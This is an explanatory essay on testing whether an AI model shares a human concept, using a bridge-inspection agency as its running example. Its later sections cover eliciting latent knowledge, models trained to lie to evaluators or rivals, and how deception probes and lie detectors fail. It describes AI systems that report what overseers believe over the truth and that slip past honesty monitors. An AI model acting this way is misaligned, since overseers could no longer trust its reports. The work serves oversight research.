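RSA = rank correlation between d_A(i, j) and d_B(i, j), over all pairs i < j.

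A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances. This is useful because nobody knows how a similarity rating of 7 out of 10 should translate into a distance between vectors.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes the sizes into account. It first subtracts the average representation from each item's, then finds the inner product K(i, j) of every two items. The score is

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²),

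where each sum runs over all i and j. A score of 1 means that the two patterns are the same apart from an overall scale, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose the engineers place three bridges on a line according to how alike they are, and two models each represent a bridge by one number:

| | Bridge A | Bridge B | Bridge C | Distances A–B, B–C, A–C | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
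| Engineers | −5 | −1 | 6 | 4, 7, 11 | – | – |
| Model 1 | −4 | −3 | 7 | 1, 10, 11 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Model 2 | −4 | 7 | −3 | 11, 10, 1 | −1 | 0.005 |

Each row already averages zero, so K(i, j) is the product of two positions. K(A, B) is 5 for the engineers and 12 for model 1. Multiplying each of the engineers' entries by model 1's matching entry and adding the nine products gives 4,225, and the denominator is 62 × 74, or 4,588. Model 1 puts the distances in the same order as the engineers, so its RSA score is perfect, but it places B too close to A, which lowers its CKA. Three bridges are far too few for a real test, because a random ordering would match perfectly one time in six.

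Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly changes neither score. But stretching it in one direction changes both the distances and the inner products, even though a linear probe could easily compensate. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about any task that depends on the input, but that two representations can have the same information about a task without having the same information about the input. Two networks may therefore share the concept an overseer cares about and still get a mediocre similarity score.

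### The odd one out

People find it hard to put a number on similarity, so psychologists often show them three items and ask which is the odd one out. The third item provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which belong together when the third item is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. For a network, researchers can pair the two items whose representations have the largest inner product and count the remaining item as the network's odd one out.

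In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this task with 1,854 everyday objects. They had 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, and gave two models the same triplets. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. For the people and for each model, the researchers then described every object by its weights on 66 dimensions, chosen to best predict the judgments.

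Many of the models' dimensions matched human ones, with 31 of ChatGPT's 66 and 42 of Gemini's having a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and technology. But people also had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked, while the models tended to divide categories more finely, such as by separating livestock from wild animals. ChatGPT's descriptions often left out an object's color, which probably explains part of the gap, but Gemini had no specific color dimensions either, even though it saw the photographs. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide across about 4,442 words that people had rated. A good average over all these words could hide a poor match on the ones people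 learn through their senses.

These dimensions summarize the models' answers, so they are evidence about behavior more than about what is inside the models. Du and colleagues checked this in two open models by also measuring similarity from internal activity. The similarities from answers and from internal activity had a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's answers matched people's similarities fairly well, at 0.70, but its internal representations reached only 0.42. The internal measurement used the last layer of the part that processes images, and another layer might have given a closer match. Still, a director who only asked the bridge model which bridges are alike could get a much more favorable result than she would by looking inside it.

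How the question is asked can matter too. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) elicited similarities from a language model in several ways. The similarities derived from the model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in those derived from people's choices. Its direct ratings of pairs of items accounted for 51% of the variation in people's ratings, but only 14% of the variation in the similarities derived from people's odd-one-out choices. That model is old, but the check takes little enough work that the director should repeat it on a new one.

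### Which level of category matches

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested vision models at three levels of category. They collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people about photographs from ImageNet. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people. The figure for people is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would score 33%.

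| Images in the triplet | People | Original models | Models trained on human-like judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Three from the same category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The original models did best at picking out an image from another category, as expected for those trained on ImageNet's labels. They were much worse at judging how categories relate to each other. One classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colors or backgrounds, whereas people would group a lizard with other animals. That classifier scored 36% on triplets of images from three different categories, barely better than guessing.

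To improve the match, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a linear transformation to one model's representations so that they predicted human judgments, including how uncertain people were. They used this teacher model to judge 10 million new triplets, then trained other models to reproduce its probabilities. After this training, all the models agreed with the majority on triplets from different categories more often than individual people did. Agreement improved less on triplets from within a category. The training also helped with more than imitating human judgments, since the models classified images better from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

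An agency could train its bridge model on the engineers' similarity judgments in the same way. But matching more judgments of the same kind would then be weaker evidence that the model has the engineers' concept, because it was trained to match them. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their models on new people, new images and other kinds of task, and the agency would need to separate testing from training in a similar way.

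### The Platonic hypothesis

An overseer would have much less to worry about if capable models all ended up with the same concepts, and those concepts were ours. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are the data that models learn from, such as a photograph and a written description of the same bridge.

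Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. They found each image's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model, then counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models, but still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 13.5% for one pair of models, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

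CKA also increased with capability, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this was mostly an artifact. Two unrelated representations get a CKA above zero when they have many dimensions relative to the number of items. If someone shuffles the items of one model at random, the average score is

√(r_A × r_B) / (n − 1),

where r is the effective number of dimensions over which a representation spreads. With 300 bridges and 60 effective dimensions on each side, random pairing gives a CKA of 0.20. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 40 layers each give 1,600 chances of a lucky result.

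Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, on shuffled data. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between capability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

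Koepke and colleagues doubt even that, because an item's nearest neighbor among only 1,024 items may not be very similar to it. When they searched for neighbors among 15 million items, the overlap dropped from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a collection that large, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable, however, if the number of neighbors grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that the improvement with more capable language models leveled off for recent ones.

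This fits the results on human judgments better than it may seem, because the models in both studies tended to group things of the same kind together. They matched each other or people less closely in how they related the kinds and arranged the items within a kind.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Ten neighbors out of 15 million cover a much smaller distance than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop comes from measuring similarity at a finer scale. Their criticism of the CKA correction is more serious. The layers with the highest chance score need not be the ones with the highest real score, and their chance score can grow faster as models get larger. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues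 could predict that drop from each model's features without comparing the models. When they fixed the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its original direction. So the global version of the hypothesis is still open, and the director should choose her layers before she computes the score.

If models do converge, it might be because they share training data and engineers build most of them in similar ways. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. Satellite images or medical scans would broaden the data, but people also design the instruments and choose where to point them. If this explanation is right, an overseer can expect a model to share the concepts that people often write about and photograph. She has much less reason to expect shared concepts from a model that learns mainly from raw strain readings.

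*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar patterns may come from spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis doesn't establish what a representation is about. The bridge model's pattern for "structurally sound", for example, could resemble one in another model only because both track maintenance visits.

### One skull, two networks

The CIFAR-10 classifiers that arranged their categories differently also made noticeably different predictions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example, using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so the picture shows the network's behavior for every possible input. Each internal neuron also produces a picture, so we can see how the network builds up its output.

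One of the networks draws a nearly symmetric skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method. The two pictures look identical.

The networks' internals are very different. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy has a patchwork of irregular patterns and doesn't represent the two sides as symmetric until its output layer. Changing any of its weights distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the copy might be organized across combinations of neurons instead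 of in individual ones, but it was still disorganized when they examined combinations and changed the weights in random directions.

They call the copy's organization a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. As a possible example in a language model, they report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. If the model had a single procedure for adding, the kind of object should not affect the total.

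The skull is strong evidence that matching behavior doesn't guarantee matching organization, since the two networks give the same output for every input. But it is weak evidence about how large models are organized, because the networks are tiny, each had to learn only one picture, and the Picbreeder network evolved through a long series of human choices that no commercial model goes through. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to large models, and they don't claim that gradient descent must always produce it.

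A fractured concept can still satisfy the definition of a concept match. Suppose the bridge model uses one variable for damage to steel bridges and another for damage to concrete ones. It represents a damaged steel bridge as (1, 0), a damaged concrete bridge as (0, 1) and a sound bridge of either kind as (0, 0). Adding the two numbers gives the engineers' concept exactly. But the two damaged bridges are 1.4 units apart, and each is only 1 unit from a sound bridge. Engineers comparing the three for soundness would pick the sound bridge as the odd one out, whereas going by the model's distances, the odd one out would be one of the damaged bridges.

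So agreement on steel and concrete bridges can show that the pieces together form the right concept for those bridges, but not that the model has a single concept that would also apply to timber. One piece may also change without the others when someone alters the model. For example, further training on steel bridges could change what the model treats as damage in steel but not in concrete, and forecasts made before the training would not reveal this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem as representations that are equivalent for observations but disagree under interventions.

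### One concept in one domain

A similarity score for a whole representation can be very weak evidence about a particular concept. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so it mostly reflects whatever varies most. Suppose the engineers' similarity judgments depend on a bridge's wear and on how cold its climate is, and the model represents road salt and cold. The three variables are independent, with a variance of 9 for cold and 1 each for wear and salt. The CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, even though the model has no information about wear.

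If the domain is restricted to bridges in a mild climate, where cold hardly varies, the CKA between the engineers and the same model falls to about zero, because only wear and salt still vary. CKA can also be higher inside the domain. If a model represents wear and salt, and salt varies as much as cold, its CKA with the engineers is about 0.01 over all bridges but 1 over salt-free bridges in a mild climate. A global score can therefore be much higher or lower than the score inside the domain, so it can't replace it.

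The score can also change with the domain even if the match is no better or worse. Ten nearest neighbors are 3% of the other bridges when the comparison includes 300 bridges and 20% when it includes 50, so the overlap expected by chance is about six times as large with 50. The engineers' agreement with each other may change too, as people's agreement about the ImageNet photographs did between levels of category, so the director has to work out both baselines again for each domain.

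A small domain also makes the score less certain. Insulla and colleagues bound the sampling error for kernel alignment, the version of CKA without centering. With 95% confidence, the score from n items exceeds the true one by at most √(118/n). This bound is 0.63 for 300 bridges, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 47,000 bridges. The bound is a worst case, so the real error is probably much smaller, but the director should estimate it by recomputing the score on random selections of her bridges before relying on the second decimal place.

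She can also make the shuffling test more demanding. Shuffling all the bridges only rules out that the two sides have nothing in common, so they would pass even if both just distinguished long spans from short ones. Gröger and colleagues note that shuffling grouped data must keep the groups intact. Similarly, the director could shuffle bridges only with others of the same span type and climate. Any similarity that comes from span type and climate then remains in the shuffled data and raises the threshold, so the model has to match the engineers on something else to exceed it.

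That something else could still be maintenance visits. She can check this by choosing triplets in which the odd one out by soundness differs from the odd one out by visits. For example, one bridge might be sound and rarely visited, another sound but visited every week because it is new, and a third visited every week because it is falling apart. The engineers are asked to compare only soundness, so they should pick the third. She then looks at the model's "structurally sound" pattern without the rest of the representation. If the first bridge's value stands out, the pattern is tracking visits, even if the overall score was high.

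## Whether probes trained inside the domain work outside it

Researchers often find a pattern such as "structurally sound" by training a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's representation. The director would take bridges that the engineers have labeled sound or unsound and fit a weight to each number in the representation, so that the weighted sum is high for sound bridges and low for unsound ones. The probe then gives a score for any bridge, including ones the engineers can't judge. She would most like to use it on those bridges, but she has no labels for them to check the scores against.

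Suppose the model has one variable for whether a bridge is sound and another for whether engineers would call it sound. A model that learned from inspection reports might well have both, because it had to predict what engineers write. Within the domain the engineers are always right, so the two variables agree on every bridge, and a probe that reads either one fits all the labels. The variables differ only where the engineers would be wrong. For example, the model might infer from a steel mill's records that a weld has a deep flaw, which an engineer would not suspect from the strain readings or the crack survey.

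The fitting method still has to produce one probe, and which one it produces can depend on the size of the numbers the model uses, which is irrelevant to whether a bridge is sound. Suppose the model represents soundness as 1 or −1 and the engineers' verdict as 2 or −2. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives the verdict twice the weight of soundness, because its values are further apart. With weights of 1 and 2, a bridge that is sound and looks sound scores 1 + 4 = 5. The bridge with the flawed weld scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the probe labels it sound as well. If the model had used the larger numbers for soundness, the same labels would have produced a probe that got this bridge right. Training on more bridges from the same domain would not correct the error.

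### Translating or simulating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same problem using an imaginary diamond vault. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. In some of these videos, the diamond seems safe only because a thief has tampered with the camera. The AI must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. So the developers train a "reporter", which uses the AI's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

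People can only label cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A "direct translator" converts the AI's variables into human ones. If the AI has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The direct translator is the function f that concept match requires. A "human simulator" uses only the predicted video and reports what a person watching it would believe. If the people who wrote the labels made any mistakes, training would favor the simulator because it would make the same mistakes.

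*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Limiting a claim to a domain of agreement doesn't remove this difficulty, because if the engineers are right about every bridge in the domain, no case in it can distinguish a translator from a simulator.

### The impossibility theorem

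*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct labels can't rule out the simulator. In the paper's setting, an AI agent answers questions about its environment, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches its own best guess. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one.

They assume that the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in at least one situation outside it. They also assume that the training method is "indifferent", meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any agent that earns the highest possible reward in every training situation. Finally, they assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the agent has the concept of soundness.

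The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, because the evaluator makes no mistakes there. An agent with an accurate model of the world that always aims to give the evaluator's answer would earn full reward in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. Where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the same wrong answer, even though its model of the world implies the right one.

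The theorem doesn't give a probability for this outcome. Real training methods favor some networks over others, and the theorem, which assumes indifference, wouldn't apply if developers could show that their method favored honest ones. A companion result is probably more pressing for an agency, because its engineers will certainly make some mistakes. If the evaluator's mistakes during training are predictable, then under some technical conditions every agent that earns the highest reward is a simulator. For example, if engineers regularly overrate freshly painted bridges, a model they train can earn the highest reward only by overrating them too. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't learn to predict them.

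The theorem covers training that depends only on behavior, because the honest agent and the simulator behave identically in training and developers can't tell them apart by their answers. Their internal computations could still differ, since the simulator has to work out what the evaluator will believe. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, to provide feedback during training, but they leave this to future work.

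### Reading the internals is not enough by itself

A probe reads the AI's internals, but the director chooses it by how well it fits the engineers' labels, and those labels are consistent with both variables. She needs another reason to prefer a probe that reads soundness. The Alignment Research Center held a contest to find such reasons and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

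One proposal is to penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal activity changes only a little. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing wrong. The true state of the room hardly changes from one attempt to the next, but a simulator's answer suddenly flips from "stolen" to "safe", so the simulator would be penalized. The proposal fails if the AI stores its picture of the world as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" is then a small change in the activity but a large change in the world it describes.

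Another idea is to penalize a reporter for using too much of the AI's internal activity, in the hope that looking up a fact requires less of it than reconstructing what a person would believe. But the truth sometimes depends on many more variables than a person's beliefs do.

These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works however the AI is built, and did not claim that trained networks usually have these structures. An agency only has to deal with the model it has, so it can learn more from experiments on real networks.

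### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the director's problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". For example, models answering for Bob said a city was the capital of its region if it was the most populous city there, and in addition problems they accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 quirky models.

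They then trained probes on Alice's questions to tell true answers from false ones, and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to detect the truth would still be right, while one that had learned to predict the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes. In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false item above every true one has an AUROC of 0. The table rescales each probe's AUROC so that 0% matches a probe that predicts Bob's answers and 100% matches one trained and tested on correct answers for Alice.

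| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Two methods that need no labels | 66% | 54% |

A contrast pair is two copies of the same question, each followed by a different one of the two possible answers, so the probe can compare the model's activity in the two cases. Difference in means uses the direction from the average representation of the false items to the average representation of the true ones. The methods that don't use labels look for a direction along which opposite answers get opposite scores.

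In the hardest test, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for predicting Bob's answers. A probe trained on Bob's questions with the correct labels reached about 0.86, almost the same as for Alice. So the models' activity still contained nearly all the information, and the transferred probes missed some of it because they used a slightly wrong direction.

The choice of layer mattered a lot. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, but some on later layers followed whatever the model was about to answer, even though they did just as well on Alice's questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore use the earliest layer where a probe's score on familiar questions covers 95% of the gap between guessing and the best score. The two methods that don't use labels rarely switched to following the model's answer, but they were less accurate to begin with.

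They also tried to detect Bob's questions without deciding what the right answers were. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A similar alarm could alert the director when the bridge model processes a bridge in an unusual way, but it wouldn't show whether the bridge is sound.

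These results are encouraging, but the experiment only separates the truth from the model's own answer. The director also has to separate the truth from what the engineers would believe. The quirky models had also learned many of the facts before the researchers trained them to give wrong answers for Bob. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might always use a method that doesn't track the truth, and go wrong only on cases that people can't check. If a bridge model worked out only what engineers would say, it would have no variable for soundness that a probe could find, much as the student network that copied its teacher's answers about bird species lost most of the other attributes.

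### A perfect score for the wrong label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail when two labels always agree in its training data. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and asks for its value. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are the same for an ally, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either.

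One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, lied to the rival in every test. Jayabahu took a probe trained on the model's final layer using only allies and tested it on rivals. Its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, which is almost perfectly wrong. For a rival, the required answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the model's activity still contained it.

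Testing the first probe on more allies would not have revealed the fault. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using different wordings of the instructions. When tested with one of these wordings, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally questions, but on rival questions one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

As with the quirky models, the probes failed at the later layers. In the models whose final-layer probes had failed, probes trained only on allies also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. This is a reason to start with the middle layers, but the director would still need bridges on which the labels differ to find out whether a probe at a given layer works for soundness.

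The prompt stated the secret bit, so a probe could succeed by reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also used prompts in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both allies and rivals could also read the inferred bit, but only from deeper layers. When Jayabahu applied a probe trained on the stated bit to the inferred one without retraining, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282. So a probe can pass a test on cases where the labels differ and still fail when the model arrives at the fact in another way. The successful probes were also trained on about twice as many examples as the ones trained only on allies, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement.

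### What lie detectors detect

The same confusion occurs in probes built to catch lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probe designs on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered factual questions as a helpful assistant and again as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to score the true replies higher than the false ones.

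Most of the earlier probes did well on this test with the Llama model, scoring an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false reply followed a prompt that set up the character, and every true reply followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then put both replies after the same character prompt.

They also built three tests in which something that normally accompanies truth favored the false answer. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the prompt had the model play someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. In the last, only the false answer followed instructions. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to score "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

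| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | False answer likelier | Character believes the false answer | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
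| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the earlier probes did worse than guessing when the true answer broke an instruction. Even the probe with by far the most training data almost always scored the false answer higher. It had apparently learned to recognize replies that followed the prompt, which are usually honest.

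The new training set is small and simple. It contains true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, the negations of those statements, and questions where the prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. In these questions, the true answer is neither the one the model was told to give nor the one it is likely to give, so the perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The result for the characters is more impressive, because none of them appeared in the training set. The new probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.90 on all three models, with and without the shared prompt.

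However, a probe that passes a list of known tests can still fail on others. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both replies followed the same character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that the probe was probably tracking something they hadn't identified.

Other studies found similar failures. *Position*, a 2026 critique of research on misaligned AI, reports that existing deception probes often react to harmless sarcasm or to someone reciting a false statement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on new examples like those in their training data, but the best probe reached only 0.722 on two unfamiliar sets combined. Almost all the probes exceeded 0.95 on the set where, as in training, honest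 and deceptive cases had identical replies and differed only in the prompt, but none exceeded 0.706 on the set where the reply itself was deceptive.

### Topics, formats and models

Studies seem at first to disagree about whether truth probes transfer between topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes for different tasks on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of probes pointed in rather different directions, and a probe worked on another task only when its direction was similar to that of the other task's probe. The study counts a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is a loose standard because it includes any angle above 60 degrees.

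*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. But probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to these types, and probes trained on cases that reversed the usual expectations about lying had an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one. So a model may have a common direction for truth even when probes transfer poorly, because training on one type may fail to find it.

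Model size may explain some of the difference. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". They failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The layer matters too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes were nearly perfect on simple facts from the fourth layer onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they mislabeled almost every negated statement. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Misleading cues remain a problem in larger models, though, since the lie detectors that favored obedient answers were used on a 70-billion-parameter model.

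A change in wording can affect a probe as much as a change in topic. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists recent evaluations in which truth probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typos. Mixing the wording of the questions also hurt some of Mallen and colleagues' probes. For one model, the methods without labels went from recovering about 60% of the gap to almost none of it, while ordinary logistic regression improved slightly.

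A broad label may also cover several patterns. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for many kinds of deception and found that their scores fell into five groups. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were closely correlated (0.84 to 0.97). "Unsound" could likewise cover one pattern for corrosion and another for fatigue, so a probe trained on corroded bridges might miss fatigued ones.

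*Rift* (2026) moves probes between models without a map between their representations. It describes each text by how similar its representation is to those of 48 reference texts. A deception probe trained on these similarities in a Qwen model also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and across languages and formats. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, but the probe still worked across languages after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. The lies and the honest replies still came from different prompts, so this control doesn't show whether the probe detects lying or an instruction to lie, which several of the earlier lie detectors failed to separate.

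How well probes transfer can also differ between versions of the same model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types of truth substantially better before a model's chat training than after. An agency that updates its bridge model therefore can't assume an old probe still measures the same thing.

### Testing a probe for soundness

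Together, these experiments show that probes can transfer from easy questions to hard ones, between many topics, and from cases where a model answers correctly to cases where it doesn't. They mostly concern truth and deception, so probes for soundness or toxicity could transfer better or worse. None shows that a probe trained on expert judgments stays accurate where the experts are wrong.

To test whether her probe tracks soundness, the director first has to list what else it could be tracking, such as the engineers' verdict, the number of maintenance visits or the model's own forecast. For each alternative, she needs bridges where it would give the wrong answer about soundness. For the engineers' verdict, she needs both sound bridges that they would condemn and unsound ones that they would pass, because a probe that gives every unusual bridge a low score would look excellent if tested only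 on the unsound ones. She can use the methods for finding disputed cases to look for candidates.

Labels are harder to get, since the engineers can't supply them for cases they would get wrong. Demolished bridges are one source. The engineers judge each bridge from the records made before its demolition, and the director compares their verdicts with what metallurgists found when they cut the welds open. There will be few such cases, so even a perfect score on them would be consistent with a fairly high error rate.

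She can create many more cases by using weaker judges, an approach that Mallen and colleagues call "sandwiching". She could give trainees only half of the records, train a probe on the bridges where they agree with the full panel, and test it on the bridges where they disagree. If the probe matches the trainees' judgments there, her method finds simulators. If it matches the panel's, her method can find something better than the opinions of the people who supplied the labels, although this doesn't test mistakes that the panel and the trainees share.

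*Telling FIBS* (2026) offers an easier way to create disagreement on facts that the model reports correctly without pressure. Researchers ask a question ten times and keep it only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint that makes the model contradict that answer. The study includes tests on Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model than those in most probe experiments. For the bridge model, the director could add a note that the chief engineer has already approved a bridge. If the model's verdict changes, a good probe's score should stay the same.

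She should settle on the probe and its layer before she looks at these results, and report each group of bridges separately. If the probe's AUROC is close to zero for one group, the information about soundness is probably there, but the probe is tracking something negatively correlated with soundness in that group. She can add some of those bridges to the training set and fit a new probe. She then needs to test the new probe on a different kind of disagreement, one she kept out of training, to find out whether it has learned soundness or just another exception.

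## Stating the certified claim and keeping it valid

Once her probe has passed such tests, the safety director can write the certificate, which records the concept the agency may rely on, where it applies and the evidence for it. The results in the example below are invented and fairly optimistic. The 3,000 bridges come from several agencies' records, since her own agency has records for only a few hundred.

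| Line | Entry | What the director may do |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | "Structurally sound": able to carry the 2026 legal load with the standard safety margin and all power off | Use the reading for decisions about legal traffic, but not about overweight trucks |
| Model | Version 4.2, with one stored probe and one fixed wording of the question | Use this combination and no other |
| Observables | High strain at the main gauges within 12 months; severe cracks in the next survey | Rely on these forecasts, but not on forecasts of buckling |
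| Situations | Steel girder highway bridges with spans of 20–60 meters, mild climates and complete records | Decide whether a bridge qualifies before running the model |
| People | Twelve licensed engineers, each working alone, with structural analysis software but without the model | Describe the result as what these engineers would judge |
| Forecast error | No disagreements on 3,000 random bridges: at most 0.1% overall, and 4% for any of 20 bridge types | Expect at most about one disagreement per 1,000 bridges |
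| Soundness error | Reading differed from the panel's majority verdict on 3 of 600 other bridges: at most 1.3% | Use the reading to bring inspections forward, but not to cancel them |
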